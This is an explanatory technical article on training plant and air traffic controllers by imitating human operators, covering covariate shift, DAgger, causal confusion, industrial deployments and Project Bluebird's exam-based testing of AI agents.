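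One of the take-off trees amounts to a rule to pull back hard on the stick if the aircraft is moving and its nose is still low, and otherwise to hold the stick level. The tree stopped pulling back when the nose angle reached 4 on the simulator's scale, but its actions took effect after a delay, so the nose usually rose to 11, close to where the pilot put it. When the trees controlled the simulator, the aircraft completed the route from take-off to landing. The trees had not learned when to move from one stage of the flight to the next, because engineers had written the code for that.

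The trees also flew very smoothly, without many of the pilots' stray movements. Researchers call this the *clean-up effect*, which Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had reported in 1990. It comes from pruning, which removes branches of a tree that rest on few examples. Pilots who drift off course through inattention correct at a different point each time, so these actions form small, scattered branches. The team pruned each tree harder and harder until it could no longer fly, then kept the smallest version that could.

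Pruning removes mistakes only if they are inconsistent. If a pilot repeats a bad habit on every flight, the tree keeps it because it is a consistent pattern. Pruning is also a danger in safety-critical work because it may remove the correct response to a rare emergency, which, like an occasional lapse, appears in only a few examples.

The clones were brittle. Bain and Sammut report that they might not cope with disturbances or a different starting position, and could fail entirely in situations outside the training data. A clone's own small errors can carry it into such situations, a problem known as covariate shift. The underlying weakness was that the trees linked situations to actions without representing a goal. If a gust pushes the aircraft to one side of the runway, a pilot knows the aim is to get back in line and can work out how, while the tree can only apply whichever branch matches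 the new readings.

Later researchers put the goals back in. In Stirling's 1995 method, an expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. A program then works out plans for many combinations of deviations and failed controls, and compresses the plans into rules. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut used pilots' behaviour to learn the goals and the control skill separately. They could then reuse the learned manoeuvres on a route that included new ones, and they describe the resulting clones as robust and readable.

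### Faults in the records

*Missing cues.* When the log leaves out a cue that operators used, such as a sound or a smell, the same recorded number can mean different things. In a kiln, falling torque usually means that the burning zone is cooling, but a fast drop can also mean that the material there has melted, according to UNIDO's paper. When the coating on the kiln wall breaks off, operators have to disregard the torque for a while. Someone looking into the kiln may be able to tell these cases apart. If a model is trained on torque alone, its training data will contain contradictory actions after the same signal. The remedy is to record the missing cue, for example with a camera or microphone, or to have operators note why they acted.

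A model can learn the wrong cue if the log pairs an action with readings from the wrong moment. *ノンコーディングAI 開発ツール「Node-AI」*, an NTT Communications brochure for a tool that builds AI models without programming, illustrates this with a sample exchange in which one colleague questions the assumed delay of 300 minutes and another resets it to 60 and reruns the experiment. With a 300-minute delay, the model might be matching an operator's actions to readings from the previous shift.

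Anticipation is harder to correct for. Suppose the tower operator sees rain coming at 14:00 and resets a valve at 14:05, and the temperature starts to fall at 14:20. In the log, the action comes before its apparent cause. Bain and Sammut concede that nobody can know what a pilot was responding to, since pilots often prepare a response before the stimulus arrives. Isaac and Sammut still improved their system by compensating for both reaction time and anticipation.

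Experts often do the same task well in different ways. Some kiln operators correct a drifting kiln by changing its speed and raw material feed together, while others leave the speed alone and adjust the fuel and draught. Pilots can hold altitude with the throttle or the elevator, so *Learning to Fly* kept its three pilots' data separate.

Combining styles can produce an action that no expert would take. Suppose that, faced with the same disturbance, half the experts open a valve by 10% and half close it by 10%. Each approach works if the operator follows it through, but leaving the valve alone lets the disturbance grow. Many models learn by minimising the average squared error of their predictions. If the model predicts a change of *a* per cent, this error is

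½(*a* − 10)² + ½(*a* + 10)² = *a*² + 100

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, where it equals 100. Predicting +10, the action half the experts took, gives an error of 200. The model therefore scores best by doing nothing, which all the experts rejected.

Averaging can help when experts differ by accident. If three experts open the valve by 8%, 10% and 12% only because their hands are unsteady, the mean of 10% is probably more reliable than picking one expert's attempt, much as in the clean-up effect. It may not be possible to tell from the numbers alone whether operators disagree by accident or because they are following different strategies. Choosing the most common action doesn't solve the problem either. When experts are evenly split, a small change in the readings could make the controller open the valve at one step and close it at the next.

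It is safer to label each record with the operator and the strategy, then either model the styles separately or choose one. Rule writers have to choose one style anyway. Sheridan and Skjøth (1984), reporting on a kiln at the Oregon Portland Cement Company, considered it a benefit that fuzzy control made decisions less dependent on each operator's control philosophy.

Operating logs contain few emergencies. Suppose the tower's log for a year holds 35,000 valve resets, ten of them made during a sensor failure. A model that gets every ordinary case right and all ten failure cases wrong is still 99.97% accurate. More months of normal running would add few examples of resets during failures. A plant can stage failures in a simulator, interview operators who lived through real ones, or leave those situations to people and interlocks.

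### Whose skill to copy

If operators differ, a plant may want to copy only the best one. The energy company Uniper says its controller for a waste-fired boiler in Germany learned from "the plant's best human operator". The boiler is hard to run because the quality of the waste keeps changing and adjustments take time to have an effect. The controller, a neural network, uses 24 measurements over an 80-minute window to operate 12 control functions, such as the dampers that regulate air. Uniper reports more than 18,000 hours of operation over 26 months, higher waste throughput and steadier steam. These are Uniper's own claims about a product it developed.

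Uniper does not say how it judged who was best. The operator with the highest throughput may not have the lowest emissions or cause the least wear on the boiler. Someone who usually works when the waste is dry will also look more skilled than a colleague who usually works when it is wet. A fair comparison would match operators on similar waste and loads, and would look at how they recovered from upsets as well as at their average performance. The best operator may also provide few examples of recovery, because they rarely let the fire get out of control.

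A controller that copies one good operator's decisions could improve on the plant's earlier results. Uniper points out that operators often manage several units at once, whereas the controller monitors the boiler all the time. It could therefore outperform the average shift even if it never made a better decision than that operator would at full attention.

The automation company ABB instead uses records of what all operators have done. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, mostly ABB researchers, describe Augmented Operator, a system they developed with the oil company OKEA and tested on data from OKEA's Draugen platform off Norway. The system analyses the plant's log of operator interventions, such as valve movements, overrides and setpoint changes, and the time between them. It extracts typical procedures for responding to an alarm or starting equipment. An operator can then look up a procedure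 and test its likely effects on a fast model of the process before acting.

The tool leaves the decision with the operator, so a poor procedure does less direct harm than it would in Uniper's closed loop. But a common procedure is not necessarily a good one. Tan and colleagues mention cases at Draugen in which an operator restarted a pump several times after it tripped. Service reports from earlier years pointed to low suction pressure as the cause. A system that only counted actions might have recommended another restart. Mined procedures therefore need a record of how each intervention turned out and review by an experienced operator before novices use them.

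In their accounts, neither company says whether operators agreed to this use of their records, or who owns the skill once it is built into a controller. Consent is especially relevant to Uniper's approach, because finding the best operator involves ranking operators against each other.

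## Training a controller on operators' decisions

The simplest way to turn demonstrations into a controller is behavioural cloning, which treats the operator's work as something to predict. Sammut and colleagues used decision trees for this in *Learning to Fly*. Engineers now often use neural networks, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Cut the log into pairs, each with a situation *s* and the action *a* that the operator took. On the butadiene tower, *s* might hold the level, temperatures, steam flow and weather over the past hour, and *a* the valve setting that the operator entered.
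2. Set some shifts aside. These held-out shifts play no part in training.
3. Choose a loss, a number for how far the model's action is from the operator's. For a valve setting this is usually the squared difference. For a choice between a few options, such as restarting or waiting, it is often the log-loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the operator's choice. The loss is 0.11 if *p* was 90% and 2.3 if *p* was 10%.
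4. Adjust the model until the average loss over all *N* training pairs is as small as possible:

   average loss = (1/*N*) × the sum of loss(model's action in *s*, operator's action *a*)

5. Check the loss on the held-out shifts.
6. Connect the resulting policy to the process. Every 15 minutes it takes in the current readings and puts out a valve setting.

This procedure does not refer to steam, waste heat or the product specification. The loss penalises any difference from the operator's decision, so the model scores worse if it improves on a poor one. The procedure also treats every pair as a separate prediction, although on a running plant each action affects the next situation.

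### Covariate shift

Unlike a program that sorts X-rays, a cloned controller affects its own later inputs. For example, the valve setting at 14:00 changes the level it reads at 14:15. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this makes errors compound and violates the usual assumption of supervised learning that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

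Skilled operators keep the tower near its target, so their records rarely show it far from there. Suppose the level stays between 48% and 52% in nearly all the records, and operators close the valve by two points for each point of level above 50%. A straight line fits these records, and so does a curve that follows the line up to 52% and then flattens out. At a level of 58%, the line would close the valve by 16 points and the curve by 4, and the records give no reason to prefer either. Operators would seldom let the level get that high, but a controller trained on their records could reach it through a run of small errors, and its response there would be a guess.

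Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the clone's action differs from the operator's, averaged over the situations that the *operator* met. Let *T* be the number of decisions, and let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

clone's total cost ≤ operator's total cost + *T*²ε

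Over *T* decisions, the chance that the clone leaves the operator's path is at most *T*ε. Once it has left, it may do badly at every remaining decision, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives a bound of *T*²ε on the extra cost. No better general bound is possible, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

The penalty is smaller if mistakes are recoverable. Let *u* be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert made all the decisions after it. The bound then becomes

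clone's total cost ≤ operator's total cost + *uT*ε

When *u* stays small however long the run is, the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But in this formula ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the *clone* reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, and held-out shifts do not measure that. The extra cost can therefore still be large if the clone never learned to bring the process back on course, even when an expert could do so easily.

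### A day on the tower

Suppose the clone errs on 1% of the tower's 96 decisions a day. The chance of a day without any error is 0.99⁹⁶, or about 38%. The effect of an error depends on whether the clone recovers. If it never does, the probability that it is off course at decision *t* is the probability that it has made at least one error by then, 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the 96 decisions gives an average of about 35 decisions off course per day.

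| After an error, the clone | Decisions off course in one day | In two days |
|---|---|---|
| never recovers | about 35 | about 107 |
| is back on course within an hour | just under 4 | just under 8 |
| corrects it at once | about 1 | about 2 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the accumulated loss if the clone recovers from its errors and triples it if it does not. The formal bound for a day without recovery is *T*²ε = 92, far above 35, because it counts every error as lasting a whole day, even one made at 23:00.

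Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. A clone that errs 0.1% of the time and never recovers would be off course for about 4.5 decisions a day, slightly worse than one that errs ten times as often but recovers within an hour. These figures are not a forecast for a real tower, where an alarm or an operator would normally intervene before 35 decisions, or almost nine hours, had passed. They also count every departure from the operator's choice as an error, including harmless ones.

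### DAgger

When the operators' records lack the situations a clone gets into, engineers can collect them. Ross and colleagues introduced a method for this, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in the paper that gives both bounds. Engineers first train a clone on the operators' records. They let it run the process, record every situation it reaches, and ask an expert for the right action in each. They add these situations and answers to the original records, train a new clone on the whole collection, and repeat. At the end they keep the clone that does best on validation data.

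In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions while the clone makes the rest. Otherwise, a badly trained clone would fill the training data with situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and enough data in each, one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the collected situations. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *u* and *T*. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both.

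A crash in a kart game is harmless, but on a live plant DAgger would put a half-trained controller in charge of a distillation tower so that it could make mistakes. Ten one-week rounds would also give operators 6,720 situations to label, and they would not be steering the process as they labelled them. An operator in control sees what the last move did before choosing the next, but when labelling would have to say what they would do in the middle of a sequence they did not choose. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, note the same difficulty in driving, where it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner gets into.

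Running DAgger in a simulator removes the danger, but engineers often choose imitation because the plant has no good simulator. Advisory mode also produces corrected examples, one each time an operator overrides a recommendation, but its data are less useful than DAgger's. The operator stops the first mistake, so the process never reaches the situations that would have followed. And if the operator tends to accept recommendations, many of the new labels will repeat the clone's answers.

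### When errors stay small and when they grow

Ross and Bagnell's bound describes a worst case, and researchers have since asked how often clones reach it. Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that training with the log-loss can remove the penalty for longer runs in some settings. Part of the intuition is that the log-losses for a day's 96 decisions add up to the log-loss for the whole day, so a clone with a low total would be likely to reproduce the entire day. A clone that gives the operator's choice a probability of 99.9% every time has a 91% chance of matching all 96 choices.

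This argument suits choices from a short list, but a valve setting is a point on a continuous scale, where exact matches hardly ever happen. If the operator enters 41.5% and the clone 41.3%, a strict count treats that as an error, so ε would be close to 100%. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the reassuring results rely on measuring error by exact matches, which a learner cannot achieve with continuous actions.

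But they then prove that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, compared with its error on the expert's records. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the process is stable, meaning that disturbances die away, both when nobody touches the controls and when the expert is in charge. In some such cases, every clone that is also smooth and predictable has this problem. If each decision makes the existing error 5% larger, for example, the error is 108 times as large after 96 decisions, so an error of 0.1 points in the valve setting becomes almost 11 points.

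The proof uses two processes, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The process the clone is controlling cannot be identified from the records. Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both processes, but the clone is trained to act as the expert did, and a policy that imitates the expert closely enough will destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a case, leaving the controls alone did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end.

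Simchowitz and colleagues built these processes to be hard, so the result does not predict that a clone would fail on a particular distillation tower. It does show that a process can settle down by itself and still be unsafe to hand to a clone. Their finding for unstable processes is stronger, because in some cases no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

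They also found ways to reduce the problem. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions in a row before it reads the sensors again. Chunks of four or eight actions helped in their simulations. This is practical for a robot arm that acts many times a second. On the tower, eight actions would mean two hours of valve settings chosen without rechecking the level, which would be hard to justify with a storm coming. Another way is to use a policy that draws its actions from a learned range of possibilities instead of giving one fixed answer.

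The most useful finding for a plant may be that plain behavioural cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of conditions and the expert keeps the process steady in all of them. A year of smooth running by an excellent operator could therefore be poorer training material than a messier set in which operators bring the level back from many starting points. Engineers could collect such a set by introducing small disturbances within safe limits and logging how operators respond. Operators stay in control throughout, which is the main advantage over DAgger.

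### Causal confusion

A clone can also match the records for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's braking very well, but when it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A clone trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the road and drives better. This error, in which the clone responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause, is called *causal confusion*.

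Control rooms have many indicators that reflect an operator's decision rather than the reasons for it. Suppose operators switch the steam loop from automatic to manual before making a large cut in heating, and the log records the mode. "Manual" then appears just before almost every large cut, so a clone can predict the cuts from the mode and learn little about the temperatures that worried the operator. It will also score well on held-out shifts, because operators switched to manual on those shifts too. In closed-loop control, however, no operator switches to manual, so the clone never makes the cut.

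The operator's previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. If operators stay within half a point of the last setting in 90 of a day's 96 decisions, a clone that only repeats the last setting will be within half a point of the operators' choice 94% of the time. It will miss the six decisions for which the plant needed an operator. Once the clone is in control, the last setting is one it chose itself, so it keeps repeating that setting.

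de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the information that clones received in several games and simulated control tasks. In the game Pong, the clone with the extra information predicted held-out actions better and played worse. They also cite driving results from another team, which trained two clones on a realistic video game. The clone that received the car's recent path predicted the held-out data better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. On the road it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had almost twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot, but the direction is the opposite of what the prediction scores would suggest.

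A clone controlling a chemical process still needs past readings. The meaning of a temperature of 80 °C depends on whether it is rising or falling, and a slow process may respond now to a change made an hour ago. But past readings also partly reveal what the operator did, so it is hard to give the clone this history without letting it rely on the operator's past action as a shortcut.

De Haan and colleagues train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then look for the subset that contains the real causes. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs, or nearly 17 million for 24 measurements, so they sample subsets at random. To choose among the resulting policies, they either run them and see which earn the highest reward, or ask an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Both methods run untested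 policies to collect information, so neither would be easy to use on a live plant.

Others have tried to avoid that step. *Fighting Copycat Agents* trains entirely from recordings, relying on prior knowledge that the misleading input is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and masks confusing inputs without asking an expert further questions, but it was tested only on balancing a pole and moving a simple simulated arm. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes causal confusion as a common problem, steers the clone's attention using records of where people looked. An eye tracker in a control room could supply similar data, but it would miss anything the operator heard.

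An easier first step is to go through the list of inputs with an operator and ask whether each one would look the same if nobody had acted. Mode switches, alarm acknowledgements and notes typed into the log would all fail this test.

### NTT's copy of the operator

NTT Communications has sold an imitation-learning system for chemical plants since April 2022. It developed the system with Yokogawa Solution Service after the failed attempt to model a reactor. By the end of 2022, several chemical manufacturers had enquired about it and some were testing whether it would work for them.

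The product began in advisory mode, showing operators a predicted setting and the factors behind it. NTT Communications says the product also shows the gap between the recommended setting and the one the operator used, and provides a way to change models when the plant switches to another product or load. The company hopes the explanations will help train young operators, and has said from the start that it wants to move towards automation.

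Using a clone in advisory mode is sensible because the operator's decisions keep the process in the kinds of situations the records cover. Covariate shift becomes a much bigger problem when the clone controls the plant directly. NTT gave no figure in 2022 for how closely the model matched its operators. Even a very high figure would not show how well the system could run a plant by itself, as the driving clones demonstrate.

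NTT concedes that a controller trained to copy operators can hardly outperform manual control, because the training loss counts any improvement on the operator's decisions as an error. The controller may do slightly better because it makes fewer slips and monitors continuously, but it cannot find a better strategy than those in the records it was trained on.

The company, which has been called NTT Docomo Business (2025) since July 2025, has since worked on making the clone fit for closed-loop control. Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration*, add a correction from ordinary feedback control:

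valve setting = clone's output + *K* × (the gap between measurement and target)

The second part is the proportional term of a PID controller, which pushes the measurement back towards the target whatever situation the clone has drifted into. This correction gives the system a goal, which cloning alone does not. The researchers used a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a standard test model in chemical engineering, to reproduce the clone's trouble with covariate shift and test how the correction affects it.

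Suppose the target is 1.0% impurity and the plant has aged, so that it now needs a valve setting of 42% where the clone still gives 40%. If each missing point of valve opening adds 0.1 points of impurity, the impurity settles at 1.2% without correction. With *K* = 5, the correction starts at one point of valve opening and shrinks as the impurity falls. The process settles at an impurity of about 1.13% and a valve setting of about 40.7%, so the correction removes a third of the error. A larger *K* would remove more, but if the valve takes a long time to affect the impurity, a strong correction overshoots and makes the process oscillate. Long delays are often why PID control did not work and a person had to do the job.

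A related patent application, *Calibration device, calibration method, and calibration program* (藤井 and 伊藤, 2026), deals with this by making the correction gentle. The system averages the gap over a past period, multiplies it by a coefficient and caps the result before adding it to the clone's output. It can work in advisory mode or in closed-loop control, which the application calls guidance and autopilot. It is meant to correct for shifts caused by the seasons, ageing equipment, changes in production volume and repairs.

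The cap protects the plant from a correction that goes too far, for example because of a faulty impurity sensor, but it also limits how much error the correction can remove. With a cap of half a point, a clone that is five points wrong stays at least four and a half points wrong. The method therefore suits slow drift, where the clone is nearly right, much better than an upset that the operators never recorded. A simulated reactor and a patent application are early evidence, and neither shows how the corrected clone would behave on a working plant.

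### Learning by trial instead

Reinforcement learning avoids this form of covariate shift because the learner trains on the situations that its own actions produce. If a policy lets the level drift to 58% in the simulator, it earns a low reward, and training tries other ways to bring the level back, thousands of times if necessary. The tower's controller trained this way on a simulator of the plant before its 35-day trial in early 2022, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. A policy trained this way can also outperform the operators, because its reward depends on the result and not on how closely it imitates them.

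Small choices in the reward determine what the policy does. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each point of level error and *w* points for each tonne of steam. One valve setting leaves an error of 1 and uses 5 tonnes, while another leaves an error of 2 and uses 4 tonnes. With *w* = 2, the rewards are −11 and −10, so the learner chooses the setting that saves steam. With *w* = 0.5, they are −3.5 and −4, so it chooses the one that keeps the level steadier. Operators make this trade-off all day without assigning a weight to it. If the reward omits valve wear, the learner may move the valve constantly, which no operator would do, and further training will not correct this.

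One reason for imitation, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), is that people can often describe the behaviour they want but struggle to express it as a reward. Engineers at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries faced this problem in non-routine manual plant operations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Technology Contributing to Imitation and Know-How Visualization*, Nakagawa, Ono and colleagues (2022) turned to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the experts' actions. Engineers can read the inferred reward, and a learner can pursue it in situations the experts never met.

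Several rewards can explain the same actions. An operator who keeps the level low every night may be saving steam or leaving room for a surge from the unit upstream. Either reward fits the records, but the two would lead to different actions on the first night when steam is cheap and a surge is likely. Asking the operator would show which reward is right faster than collecting more data. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse methods, unless the learner can also try actions on the process or a simulator.

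The simulator is the other weak point. If the simulated valve acts at once but the real one takes ten minutes, the learner will be rewarded for quick, strong corrections that would make conditions in the real tower oscillate. A clone trained on the plant's records is at least based on how the real valve behaved.

In Japan, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka's *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* combined deep reinforcement learning with a dynamic plant simulator to draw up procedures for human operators, so a person still judges each step. More recently, a project at AIST, a Japanese national research institute, used simulation to make up for a shortage of training data. Its leader, 中田, reported in *人工知能とシミュレーション技術の融合* control of a large chemical plant at the level of veteran operators. In a summary of the following year's work, 中田 wrote that the simple digital twins used until then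 had made it hard to plan the best control, because real systems have many variables, disturbances and unknowns. With a more detailed model, the project again reported efficiency equal to that of skilled people.

It is unclear from either summary whether the plant was real or simulated. This is important because a policy can match veterans on a simulator partly by exploiting the simulator's faults. The claim in both years is also only that the policy equalled the operators. Testing whether a learned policy outperforms a plant's operators requires a comparison on the real process, under the same weather, feed and load.

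## Testing the system before it controls anything real

A developer can score a trained system in minutes by comparing its decisions with those in the operators' records. A low score points to a problem, but a high one proves little, as the driving clones showed. The records don't show where the system's decisions would have led. Suppose two aircraft were converging, and the controller turned the first one left, but the system would have turned the second one right. The comparison counts this as an error, though both turns may be equally safe. The next entry in the record shows the aircraft where the controller's turn put them, so the comparison cannot reveal whether the system's turn would have brought the second aircraft too close to a third.

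### Replay, simulation and staged faults

Replay tests a little more than comparing decisions one by one does. Engineers feed the system recorded data in order and at the original pace, and nobody acts on its outputs. On the butadiene tower, this would show whether the system handles a missing reading, responds in time and keeps its valve settings within a sensible range, but not whether those settings would keep the level steady.

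To test how the system handles the consequences of its own decisions, engineers need closed-loop simulation, in which a simulator carries out each decision and calculates what happens next. If a run of small errors takes the level to 58%, the system has to deal with it. If a policy learned in a simulator, a second, independent simulator is a better test, because the policy may be exploiting faults in the first.

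Testers also have to stage the emergencies that ordinary simulated days lack, such as a drifting sensor, a sticking valve or a storm while a pump is out of service. They can only stage faults that somebody has thought of. Experienced operators should watch the runs, because a system can keep every measured quantity within limits in a way that no operator would accept. For example, a controller that holds the level just below the alarm all night would pass a test that only counted alarms.

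### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird has worked through much of this sequence for air traffic control. It is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, and it develops AI agents that give instructions to aircraft. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) place these agents between Levels 2 and 3 on EASA's scale because they choose and carry out actions that a person can override.

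The agents are trained and tested in a digital twin, a simulator fitted to data from one real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin reproduces the high-altitude airspace of the London Area Control Centre, using records of over 20 million flights since 2016. A tester chooses one or more of the 32 sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths until they enter one of the agent's sectors, where the twin calculates their movements from the agent's instructions.

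This closes the loop and keeps the traffic realistic, but the aircraft in neighbouring airspace still fly as recorded, even if the agent hands over an aircraft in an awkward position.

The twin also has to reproduce what controllers do not know, such as an aircraft's weight or how promptly its pilot will respond. It starts from a standard performance model called BADA, which treats climbing as a matter of energy. Leaving out a temperature correction,

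rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × the share of energy that goes into height

BADA models every aircraft of a given type identically. The twin adds random corrections to thrust, drag and speed, drawn from a distribution learned from real flights, so the same instruction produces a different climb each time. Agents see a wind forecast but not the actual wind that moves the aircraft. Without this variation, an agent could learn the simulator's exact paths and then do badly with real traffic.

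The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 hours of traffic take about 20 hours. It is less well equipped for emergencies, and testers still have to set up radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions by hand. Keane and colleagues also want to exclude emergency, military and police aircraft from the real-world data.

The researchers use large language models to write new traffic scenarios from a text request. GPT-5 met all their benchmarks after a feedback loop flagged its errors. The benchmarks check, for example, whether a scenario has the requested number of aircraft and routes. They do not show that the traffic resembles a bad day in real operations, and the researchers have yet to add unexpected events such as storms, though they plan to.

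### Machine Basic Training

The project's expert test is unusual because it comes from an existing exam for people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees and called the result Machine Basic Training. The course follows the UK regulator's requirements, uses a fictional sector called Medway, and has 39 objectives that instructors assess through practical work. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which parts of the task an agent should have to do.

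Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty. The final exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. In the exam, an agent controls traffic for three runs of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches. The instructor then writes a report on each run and grades four competencies:

- *safety*, which includes keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically;
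- *controlling*, or giving effective instructions;
- *planning* for traffic still to come;
- *coordination*, or delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

The instructor marks each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor reads the three reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory, without a fixed pass mark. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. A small isolated mistake is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated one may.

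The human course also grades communication and human factors, which Carvell and colleagues left out of scope. Agents send instructions as fixed-wording text and don't have to check pilots' read-backs, whereas a human controller has to catch the error if a pilot told to climb to 31,000 feet reads back 33,000. Agents also don't negotiate with neighbouring sectors. Testers can switch the wind off if an agent can't handle it. Human factors covers a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes, and Carvell and colleagues call translating it for machines a critical part of future work. Bluebird researchers address trust separately, in *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

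### Hawk and Falcon

Two prototype agents took the exam. One of them, Hawk, uses rules that its developers drew from training materials, long interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. It applies one set of rules to keep aircraft apart, then another to shorten their routes and get them to cruising height sooner. Engineers can read these rules, as they can those of the cement-kiln controllers.

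Falcon uses optimisation to look for a safe and efficient combination of aircraft plans. It represents each plan as a series of waypoints and heights, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the better ones.

| Agent and exam | Competencies judged satisfactory | Competencies judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
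| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. In the individual runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because its solutions looked more like the techniques that instructors teach. Rewarding familiar techniques is partly about safety, since orderly traffic is easier for others to follow, but it could also penalise an agent for a sound method that instructors don't recognise.

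Written reports can help developers improve a system, as they did with Hawk. In January, the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their exit levels, one by so much that it involved two sectors above, and doubted that Hawk was considering the wider picture. The developers changed its rules to spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

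Part of the gain may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues refer to three final exercises used to assess the agents, so Hawk may have faced the same three both times. Its developers had also read comments on the first attempt before the second. Keane and colleagues report that the course has 12 versions of the final assessment, which would allow a new set for each round.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. That is true if one counts competencies, but the missing one is safety.

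### Faults that the scores miss

Neither agent let aircraft get closer than the minimum distance, so a test that counted only breaches of that minimum would have given both a perfect safety record. The instructors failed both agents for not *ensuring* separation. Trainees learn to do this by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Hawk's report listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

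Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 34,000 feet and another needs to climb from 30,000 to 38,000. A forecast puts them 8 nautical miles apart when the second passes through 34,000. An agent that trusts the forecast clears the second aircraft to climb all the way. If it climbs more slowly than expected and the radio then fails, the gap might be only 3 miles. A trained controller would clear it to 33,000 feet and wait until the two had passed. Both methods usually give the same result, so only an observer who knows what could have gone wrong will score the agent's method lower.

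This supports Carvell and colleagues' argument that good controlling is hard to reduce to numbers. But once instructors have named a fault, engineers can often measure it. Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" score that projects each aircraft's path with wide margins of uncertainty and checks whether separation would hold with no further intervention. An automatic score like this could screen thousands of simulated hours and pick out the doubtful runs for instructors to watch. Instructors would still need to find faults that no score yet measures.

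Controllers' judgement has also helped to test tools in real sectors. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which aircraft are relevant to each other. Researchers adapted it after controllers commented on it, for example to handle aircraft following one another under speed control. They then asked controllers to assess it on 50 new still images of traffic. Still images suit a tool that only highlights aircraft, but an agent that controls aircraft needs to be tested on moving traffic.

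### How far the instructors agreed

Expert grades are useful only if they do not depend too heavily on which expert gives them. To check this, Carvell and colleagues mixed replays of human trainees with runs by agents and asked instructors to grade them independently. At least seven instructors graded each of the 19 scenarios, which lasted about 30 minutes each.

The average correlation between two instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. These are nearly the same finding stated twice. For *m* instructors who rank everything without ties,

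average rho = (*m* × W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58.

The researchers shuffled the scores at random many times and got clearly lower correlations, so chance does not explain the agreement. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, which suggests that the agents' behaviour did not confuse them.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. For a single instructor that seems generous, since a correlation of 0.59 means that one instructor's ranking accounts for only about 35% of the variation in another's. Averaging several instructors' grades would help. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of an average over *k* graders is

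*k* × 0.59 ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.59)

which comes to about 0.81 for three graders and 0.91 for seven. Having three instructors grade every exam run would therefore be a cheap improvement. It would not correct a blind spot that all the instructors share.

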